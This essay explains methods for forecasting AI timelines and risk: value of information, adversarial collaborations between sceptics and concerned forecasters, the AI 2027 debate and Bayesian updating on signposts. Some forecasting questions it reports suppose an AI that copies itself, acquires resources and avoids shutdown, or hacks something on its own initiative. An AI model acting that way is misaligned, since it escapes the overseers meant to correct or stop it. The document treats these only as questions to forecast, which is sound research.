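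The same event can even move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. The experts thought extinction would be more likely if there were no aligned AGI in 2070, presumably because they pictured an unaligned one. The superforecasters would have lowered their estimates slightly, and the researchers suspect that they pictured a world with no AGI at all. Those worlds differ in whether AGI exists by 2070, which is what a timeline forecast is meant to estimate.

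Rare catastrophes can dominate a tree about extinction in a way that they can't dominate most trees about timelines. The superforecaster who gave the 25% rating started from a 0.1% chance of extinction, and half of that risk depended on one event with a 0.5% chance. For someone who gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance, an event with a 0.5% chance would be worth only about 0.7% of the maximum, even if it made transformative AI by then certain.

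The method itself carries over. The invented shop from earlier, with a 20% chance of success, can be the first fork in a tree about transformative AI by 2040. The second might be whether American labour productivity grows by at least 4% in both 2031 and 2032. Suppose the forecaster gives that a 40% chance if the shop succeeds and a 10% chance if it fails:

| Shop succeeds by 2028 | Productivity surges by 2032 | Chance of this path | Transformative AI by 2040 |
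|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8% | 80% |
| Yes | No | 12% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 70% |
| No | No | 72% | 20% |

The weighted average is still 30%, and the shop's result alone still moves the forecast to 50% or 25%. But once the forecaster knows productivity has surged, the shop's result makes a difference of only ten percentage points, so it is useful mainly because it arrives four years sooner.

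In the original study, the experts found the questions for 2050–2070 far more informative than those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = .043). Signposts for 2050–2070 are useless to anyone deciding what to do about AI that may arrive in the 2030s. A timeline tree would need nearer dates and events that point to a later arrival, whereas most of the interviews followed a path of rising risk. The researchers regretted not asking interviewees how likely each event was, and added that question to the script they published for others to use.

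The discarded questions are a reasonable place to look for candidate signposts. One asks whether progress in Nvidia's chips will slow so much that their performance on standard machine-learning tasks takes five years or more to double. Another asks whether an AI that scores below 70% in the exams for an economics degree will score at least 90% after studying the course materials. Neither was a good enough indicator of extinction to reach the main survey, but either might help a forecaster judge the pace of AI.

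### The posted questions and later work

No published conditional tree appears to end in an arrival date for transformative AI, though a little-noticed one may exist. The original extinction questions are still the most visible product of the method. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a series of ten questions on Metaculus that runs until July 2100. It includes the ultimate question, the first four events in the table of scores, and a conditional pair linking each event to extinction. Two of the events have deadlines in 2030 and two in 2050. The power-seeking event could resolve much earlier, because its criteria are met if developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million after it hacks something on its own initiative. The researchers suggest surveying their participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether people change their forecasts as they said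 they would.

Manifold's companion market, *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*, shows how little can be learned from a posted question that few people trade. In May 2026, its prices implied a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they did not. The chance was 13% if deep learning revenue kept doubling and 5% if it did not. By the coherence identity, the overall chance of extinction must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it could only be 13%. That would mean traders considered the shutdown practically impossible and the doubling practically certain.

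The 2024 study suggested using language models for some of the work because it took so much labour. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models find informative events. It gave eight models up to ten news articles about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, none of them chosen as forecasts of AI's arrival. For each question, each model wrote one shorter-term question that should resolve within a particular 30-day window. A separate AI system determined when the answer to the new question became known, and the researchers compared the original question's market price over the 24 hours before and after. The market shows only how the price responded to the actual answer, but averaging the size of the change over many questions gives an estimate of VOI, provided that prices behave like well-calibrated beliefs. This method doesn't rely on people's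 guesses about how they would react.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, because prices are always moving. Picking the largest move in hindsight scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may improve on these results.

Small differences in wording also had large effects. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one model's question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits around the arrests, but by only 0.002 bits around the charges four days later, because traders had already taken most of the news into account. Someone choosing a signpost for AI timelines also has to choose between an early sign and its official confirmation.

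A language model may also be wrong about what its own forecasts depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which factual questions would divide their forecasts of basketball games and Metaculus events. The researchers then had models forecast each event many times and looked for the facts on which those forecasts disagreed. For one game, the model predicted a disagreement about free throws, but its forecasts differed over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The researchers pooled the predicted and actual disagreements and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Fewer groups contained both kinds than when the researchers randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels.

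The predicted questions may still be useful despite that result. A model could name a very informative event even if its forecasts differed over something else, and many of the disagreements were about facts already on record, whereas a signpost has to be a future event. But a model's list of cruxes is weak evidence of what would change its forecast. Reber and colleagues recommend generating many forecasts and comparing their reasoning, which takes more work than asking for a list. People building a timeline tree with a language model could do the same, and then check whether the model's forecast changes when they tell it that a proposed event has happened.

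## Finding events on which opponents disagree

An event can inform two forecasters without bringing them any closer to agreement. Suppose Clara gives transformative AI by 2040 a 60% chance and David gives it 40%. Both think there is a 50% chance that an AI system will prove some famous theorem by 2028. If one does, Clara will go up to 70% and David to 50%. If none does, Clara will drop to 50% and David to 30%. Learning the outcome would remove about 3% of each person's uncertainty, which makes the theorem a decent signpost for either of them, but they will still be 20 percentage points apart either way.

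In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look together for events that would distinguish between their views. A neutral moderator usually checks that each side can describe the other's position fairly, and then both sides agree in advance which results would move them towards each other. The profitable shop from earlier could be such an event for Clara and David. Suppose Clara thinks the shop is 80% likely to succeed and David thinks it is 40% likely, but both would hold a 70% forecast after a success and a 20% forecast after a failure. Either result would end their disagreement, because it came entirely from their different expectations about the shop.

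### The value of discrimination

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which two people can expect their disagreement about U to shrink when they learn whether c happened. It equals their current disagreement minus the average of their disagreements if c happens and if it doesn't. A negative VOD means they can expect their disagreement to grow.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. They add up the KL divergence, the measure behind VOI, in both directions. For forecasts p and q, the total is

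KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)

Averaging the two branches requires a single probability for c, but the two people may disagree on it, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds. Clara's odds on the shop are 4:1 and David's are 2:3, so the compromise is 62%. Dividing VOD by the present disagreement expresses it as a percentage of the maximum. The shop scores 100%. The theorem scores about −4%, because a 20-point gap is slightly larger on the logarithmic scale when it lies further from 50%.

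Two people who give an event the same probability can't expect it to bring their forecasts closer together. Each person's forecast today is the average of their forecasts if the event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. When both use the same weights, today's gap is also the weighted average of the two future gaps, unless they would swap places after one outcome, in which case the expected gap is larger than today's. One outcome may still bring them closer, but the other will push them apart by enough to cancel this on average. So an event has a positive VOD only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. The direction of the disagreement also matters. If an event would raise both forecasts, the person with the higher forecast must be the one who thinks it more likely.

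### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a collaboration that took place in April and May 2023. Its ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so timelines were only one component of a question about risk. They defined a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

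Twenty-two people took part in the project. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

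Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and tried to think of events by 2030 that would change their minds. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and wrote four more for forecasts of about an hour.

The discussion changed the forecasts very little. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk, in the spring after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

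### The strongest cruxes for 2030

The table shows each group's median probability for some of the events, and the median VOD across all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.81% |
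| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.11% |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.43% |
| The American economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.09% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | −1.64% |
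| The United States adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.33% |

The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find those abilities in the most advanced models. This question, counting its quick and careful versions together, was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. In the pair behind the 5.35% figure, a sceptic whom the researchers call Blake gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and a concerned participant called Yael gave it 22.9%. Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. A positive finding would barely change Blake's forecast. Yael's would rise to 30.5% after a positive finding and fall to 19.4% without one.

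A positive finding would therefore widen this pair's gap to about 30 points. They could expect to converge only because they would probably see no such finding, and Yael would then worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but they simply take 5.35% off the original gap. Averaging the two future gaps gives 21.7, so the pair could expect their gap to narrow by about one point. Even this depends on giving some weight to Blake's probability of a positive finding. At Yael's own 31.5%, the possible rise and fall cancel out, leaving the expected gap unchanged.

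The questions at the bottom of the table widened the disagreement because the concerned group thought reassuring events more likely than the sceptics did. A participant called Riley, who began with an estimate of 30%, would lower it to 15% if the alignment researchers halved theirs and raise it to 34% if they didn't. Riley's sceptical partner, Claire, would keep the same estimate either way. Both expected that the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the likely result was that Riley's estimate would rise slightly and the gap between the two would grow.

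The two groups also found different questions informative. For the sceptics, the question with the highest value of information was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% risk. For the concerned group, it was the one about alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that persuasive evidence had appeared. Apart from that similarity, the groups' top five questions had nothing in common. Six questions, including the one about American growth, had no value of information for the median person in either group.

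Better questions may exist, and the researchers invited readers to send them. But even with better questions, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1% without contradicting themselves. The forecasts also depended on how long participants thought about them. If two increasingly deadly AI disasters happened, the median concerned participant who answered quickly would have gone up to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which implied that the same disasters would make participants less worried.

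### Agreement and disagreement over longer periods

How much timelines mattered to the dispute depended on the milestone. Asked whether AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and reluctance to deploy powerful systems. A question about what happens after AI reaches the 95% level might therefore separate the groups, while one about reaching it this century would hardly do so.

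The clearest disagreement about timelines was over economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that world output would reach at least 115% of its previous peak in some year before 2071. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But the question was a divergent crux for risk, because such growth would lead ten of the 22 participants to raise their estimate of catastrophe and eight to lower it, while four would leave it unchanged. Some thought that growth on that scale would show that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. For a forecaster who defines transformative AI by its effect on growth, the same question would be close to U.

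The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group put 35% before 2100, compared with the sceptics' 7.6%, while the sceptics put 20% after 2200. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly is therefore about when, although they remained far apart on extinction this century.

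Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events by 2030 explain little of the dispute and that some of it goes beyond AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought historical base rates were a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. If so, the difference in reasoning could partly result from the disagreement.

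### What the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics both expect

A more direct test for timelines came at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where *AI 2027* co-authors and their best-known critics looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. In November, Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* co-authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

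They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. It has to be able to learn, adapt to new situations and work on its own. These are the dated expectations they share:

| Date | Expectation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 or 2028 | AI matches or beats experts on every capability benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | Possible |
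| End of 2029 | AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | Nobody would be very surprised |
| 2029 | AI is still too unreliable for settings that need high assurance | Possible |
| Before 2029 | Strong AGI does not arrive | Probable |
| Early 2029 | The world looks much as it did in 2025, people still do most jobs, and AI can't independently discover new science | Probable |

None of these deadlines has passed, but evidence from 2026 bears on two of the expectations. The benchmark forecast included even ARC-AGI-3, a test on which people can solve every environment. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) put the best AI score at about 0.5%. By September, the foundation had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one with features that OpenAI had designed. Whether AI has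 nearly reached the human level on this test or is still well short of it therefore depends on which set-up counts.

The expectation about science looks more doubtful. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model it had not made public, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The six writers did not settle what "independently" means or whether mathematics is a science, so it is unclear whether these manuscripts count against the forecast. OpenAI used the same model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem. A valid solution could satisfy the mathematics question in the 2023 collaboration, though judging by the medians, neither group would change its estimate of catastrophe much.

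### Where they part, and what would change their minds

The two sides disagree about what happens after AI can do much of AI research. The *AI 2027* side thinks strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade, with median dates ranging from 2030 for Kokotajlo to 2035 for his co-author Eli Lifland. Those dates were two to four years later than their April estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two sides also disagree about how soon developers will fix AI's everyday unreliability. The *AI 2027* side thinks this will plausibly happen within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

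Both sides expect AI to saturate some benchmarks, but they disagree about what that would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are poor measures of real work, so high scores would not show that AI could replace software engineers. The others treat some of them, such as the research-engineering test RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. A high score could therefore shorten their timeline without changing Narayanan and Kapoor's.

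Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The Asterisk article gives no comparable observation that would count against *AI 2027*. A commenter asked both sides what evidence in the next two or three years would most change their views.

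Strong AGI would itself arrive too late to be much use as a signpost. Recursive self-improvement could arrive earlier, but nobody has said how to recognise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". That month Anthropic estimated, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said they expect automation to increase gradually, so they could accept that figure without changing their forecast. A usable signpost would need a threshold and measurement by someone outside the company.

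### Whether such opponents have anything to test

One explanation for the failed search is that the two sides have different causal models, which leave them no useful middle ground. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory, in adoption and learning from the real world. Both models predict much the same thing until AI automates research.

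The two sides can also read the same figures differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They take this as a reason to doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. It also expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces. If a signpost were about "adoption", the two sides would have the same disagreement over its resolution criteria.

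Finding that opponents make the same predictions is still useful, because it shows that a saturated benchmark, or an ordinary-looking 2028, would not be a victory for either side. This matters in a debate where people on both sides could take GPT-5 as confirmation. If two views give an event the same probability, its likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, so neither outcome favours either view. Early evidence therefore cannot decide between the two views where their forecasts match.

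But the Asterisk article gives no probabilities for the shared expectations, and "possible" could mean 20% to one person and 70% to another. The expectation that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 may hide such a difference, since Kokotajlo's 27% for roughly comparable AI by 2028 and a critic's 1% would both count as "probably not". If that AI arrived by 2028, the result would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of 27, while its absence would favour the critic's by a factor of only about 1.4.

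A better candidate might be how much practice AI needs to learn a job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious improvement on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in months, and that the argument for slow progress assumes AI will never learn as efficiently as people do. Each side could estimate the probability that an AI system will learn an unfamiliar and consequential job by the end of 2028 with no more practice than a human trainee gets. If the *AI 2027* side gave the higher number, the question would meet one condition for a positive VOD. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to say how much a success would change their views, and they might answer that regulators and employers would still take decades to allow such systems into most jobs.

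## Saying in advance how far an answer will change a forecast

A forecaster who promises to change a forecast by a given amount if an event occurs has to estimate how likely that event is if transformative AI is coming by the date in question, and how likely it is otherwise. Bayes' rule turns the two estimates into an exact update. If they are nearly equal, as they might be for Narayanan and Kapoor, even a startling event should hardly change the forecast.

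### The odds form of Bayes' rule

There are two ways to calculate the probability that both U and c happen. One starts from the futures that contain U and takes the share of them that also contain c. The other starts from the futures that contain c and takes the share that also contain U. Both must give the same answer:

P(U) × P(c|U) = P(c) × P(U|c)

Dividing by P(c) gives Bayes' rule, and the same steps work for the futures without U:

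P(U|c) = P(U) × P(c|U) / P(c)

P(not U|c) = P(not U) × P(c|not U) / P(c)

Dividing the first of these by the second removes P(c) and leaves the odds form:

P(U|c) / P(not U|c) = P(U) / P(not U) × P(c|U) / P(c|not U)

The left-hand side is the new odds on U. The right-hand side is the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of c if U is true divided by the probability of c if U is false. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

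The absence of c also has a likelihood ratio, P(not c|U) / P(not c|not U). If c is more likely with U than without it, then its absence must be less likely with U than without it. So when one ratio is above 1, the other is below 1, and a forecaster who would raise the probability of U if c happens must lower it if c doesn't. A forecaster with ten rules that could only shorten their timeline would expect a shorter one whatever happened, but anyone who expects to hold a higher probability next year should already hold it today.

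A coherent forecaster can still expect to become more certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that a year of new data should on average narrow its forecast for automated coding, but that a year of slow progress might widen it by spreading the probability over more distant years.

### Christiano's rule for the Olympiad

Christiano said he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if an AI won Olympiad gold by 2025. He didn't say what his forecast would be if none did, but his other numbers imply 23.7%. He gave gold an 8% chance, so it would come in 80 of 1,000 possible futures, and 40% of those, or 32, would contain transformative AI by 2040. His starting forecast of 25% puts transformative AI in 250 of the 1,000 futures, so the other 218 must be among the 920 without gold.

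The same count gives the likelihood ratio. Gold happens in 32 of the 250 futures with transformative AI (12.8%) and in 48 of the 750 without it (6.4%), so the ratio is 2. Gold therefore doubles the odds of transformative AI, from 1:3 to 2:3.

He also promised that gold would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to perhaps 50%. A hard takeoff is a very abrupt jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

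| | Transformative AI by 2040 | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in February 2022 | 25% | 30% |
| Forecast if an AI wins gold | 40% | 50% |
| Implied forecast if none does | 23.7% | 28.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of gold | 2 | 2.33 |
| Likelihood ratio of no gold | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Value of information | 0.007 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Percent of maximum | 0.8% | 1.3% |

For transformative AI, about nine-tenths of the value comes from the branch he gave an 8% chance. The invented shop's success would raise the forecast as much as the hard takeoff promise would, but its failure would lower it more, to 25%, because the forecaster thought the shop was more likely to succeed.

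Christiano also covered some of the results in between. He put the chance of a bronze or silver at maybe 20% and said that neither would lead to any of these updates. If a lesser medal would leave him at exactly 25%, then the whole fall has to come from the remaining 72% of futures, in which no AI wins any medal:

(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.25) / 0.72 = 23.3%

He was less exact about a narrow win. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would shift his forecast in the same direction but "somewhat" less. He gave no number, so readers could not hold him to a specific change.

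He also listed beliefs that the result would hardly affect. The bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas with heavy investment, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. It would also be weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Saying this beforehand made it harder for him, or anyone else, to claim later that a gold medal had settled those arguments.

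### Credit for the better forecaster

An event can change how much people trust two forecasters as well as what they think about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, took the other side of the bet and gave gold a 16% chance. That was twice Christiano's figure, so gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of what Christiano called "epistemic credit":

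log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn much less, because he had given that outcome only slightly more probability than Yudkowsky had:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit

The odds form applies here too, with "Yudkowsky is the better guide" in place of U. An observer who trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight otherwise. The factor of two is one bit, which measures the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters after a gold, whereas the 0.007 bits in the table above measure what Christiano expected to learn about transformative AI, averaged over both results.

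Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits of credit if his own probability was right, and Yudkowsky 0.05 bits if his was. An observer who trusts both men equally needs 3.3 bits to favor one of them ten to one, so if Christiano's probabilities were right, he would need about 80 independent bets like this one. He wrote that such updates are slow and that a larger portfolio of bets would be better.

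Yudkowsky had at first said only "at least 16%". Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for a win and asked him, if so, to state a higher number beforehand, because Yudkowsky would then also lose more if no gold came. One reader who posted an estimate of 30% stood to gain 1.9 bits on Christiano or lose 0.4.

The post originally included the weights of 2 and 1.1. One commenter called doubling Yudkowsky's weight "far too strong", given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested something like 1.05 and 1.005. The discussion produced two reasons for using smaller weights. Observers already have other evidence about both men, which may overlap with this result. The bet also compared a few hours' thought by each of them, whereas observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

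A small calculation shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the men's numbers follow from their models, and that otherwise both models imply a 12% chance of gold. Yudkowsky's model then gives gold a 12.4% chance (10% of 16% plus 90% of 12%), and Christiano's gives it 11.6%. The likelihood ratio favouring Yudkowsky if there is a gold falls from 2 to 1.07, and the ratio favouring Christiano if there is no gold falls from 1.1 to 1.01. Both results are close to the commenter's figures.

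Christiano basically agreed. He moved the weights into a footnote, where he still endorsed the method in general but said it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other". The one bit stayed in the main text. This correction seems fair, but it replaced a number with a discount of unknown size, which observers had to choose for themselves.

### Turning the pace of progress into a date

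Some forecasters publish a whole trajectory and then adjust their dates according to how fast events follow it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues laid out such a trajectory, with many dated numbers, in *AI 2027* (3 April 2025). According to a later note, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, while their medians were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how the group uses the scenario. The forecasters write a detailed trajectory, wait, and check whether events are roughly on track. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario, then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. A quantity that takes twelve months to make a gain that the scenario expected in six is moving at 50% of the predicted pace. With dates written as decimals, the conversion is

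new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

The scenario has AI fully automating coding around the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace up to the end of 2025. At that pace, full coding automation would arrive at 2025.25 + 1.75/0.65 = 2027.9. In August, the group revised the pace to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The table applies the formula to each figure.

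| Pace | Basis | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 84% | February, median of individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 70% | August, low end | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August, Kokotajlo's figure | August 2027 | December 2028 |
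| 90% | August, high end | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In February the group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for that moved its range from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The start of the new range was still earlier than Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation, which was then 2029. So on this measure, a result that seemed to count against the scenario was a reason for him to shorten his timeline.

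An advantage of the rule is that it can move a forecast in either direction. But it takes the observed pace at face value, whereas a likelihood ratio compares how likely nine months at 65% would be if AI were coming soon and if it weren't. Short runs of data are noisy, and the most important steps may not proceed at the same speed as the early ones. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in practice, and in August it moved his forecast by one month.

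The August update adds a second conversion, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and an uplift of 1.04 today, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

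With this rule, a reader can work out exactly how next year's uplift figure would change the forecast date. The rule still depends on the 20 being right. One reader objected that a speed-up multiplies the work of human programmers, so even an enormous one wouldn't show that AI could work without them.

### Which parts of the grading came first

The predictions in *AI 2027* were published before the results were known, and many are easy to check. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. The scenario put the leading company's annualized revenue at $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

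Other parts of the calculation, such as the choice of average, appear to have been decided during the grading itself. Seven of the 15 individual predictions in February concerned computing power, and the AI Futures Project preferred to average across categories so that subject didn't dominate, which is sensible. But the individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, and by the formula, choosing 84% instead of 58% moves the forecast for full coding automation by eleven months.

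Even the target was uncertain for one important measure, METR's estimate of the 80% time horizon, which is the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group had shared in 2025, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either on schedule or well behind, depending on which of the two readers used. A similar problem will arise at the end of 2026. If AI progresses at the speed in *AI 2027*, the original model predicts an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while the group's newer model predicts about a year, so a three-week result would be on schedule only under the original model.

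The group also changed which predictions it graded. For the August grading, it dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, calling them old. It skipped a prediction about a Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data. The largest miss in August was public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people paid to AI. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a member suggested that perhaps the group should have left salience out, because public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster or slower. Excluding it would have produced an earlier date. The argument is good, but the group could have made it in April 2025, before anyone knew that this prediction would fail.

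The hardest case is research uplift, which measures how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published a randomized trial in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. After seeing it, the group lowered its estimate of the uplift in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

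Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.40 over the period, and the group now thinks it really rose from 1.02 to 1.21. Measured from the original baseline, uplift has gained 0.01 of a predicted 0.20, or 5% of the predicted pace. Measured from the revised baseline, it has gained 0.19, or 95%. The percentages differ because uplift rose almost as much as predicted but from a lower starting point, which leaves it far below the forecast level of 1.40.

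The group graded from its original baseline, which made its record look worse. One of the authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project that this was "arguably" too harsh. Keeping the original baseline seems right for judging the 2025 forecast, because the group misjudged how useful AI was, but the revised slope is probably more informative for projecting a date. The group could have written a rule in advance specifying which baseline to use for each purpose if a later study changed the estimate.

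### Why correlated signposts don't multiply

A scenario contains many signposts, and so do most lists of milestones. It is tempting to multiply all their likelihood ratios together. For two events, the correct formula is

P(c₁|U) / P(c₁|not U) × P(c₂|U and c₁) / P(c₂|not U and c₁)

The second ratio is for c₂ once c₁ is known. It equals the ordinary ratio for c₂ if c₁ and c₂ are independent both in futures with U and in futures without it. AI milestones are rarely independent in this way, because one new training method can produce several of them.

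Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance and watches two mathematics competitions. An AI has a 40% chance of winning each one if transformative AI is coming by 2040, and a 20% chance otherwise. Either win alone has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise the forecast to 40%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4 for winning both, which would raise the forecast to 57%.

But suppose the competitions require much the same skills, so that an AI that wins the first has a 90% chance of winning the second if transformative AI is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. The second win has a ratio of only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The two wins together have a ratio of 2.25, and the forecast rises to 43%.

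| Result | Chance of this result | Correct forecast | Forecast from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins both | 21% | 43% | 57% |
| AI wins only one | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| AI wins neither | 71% | 20% | 16% |

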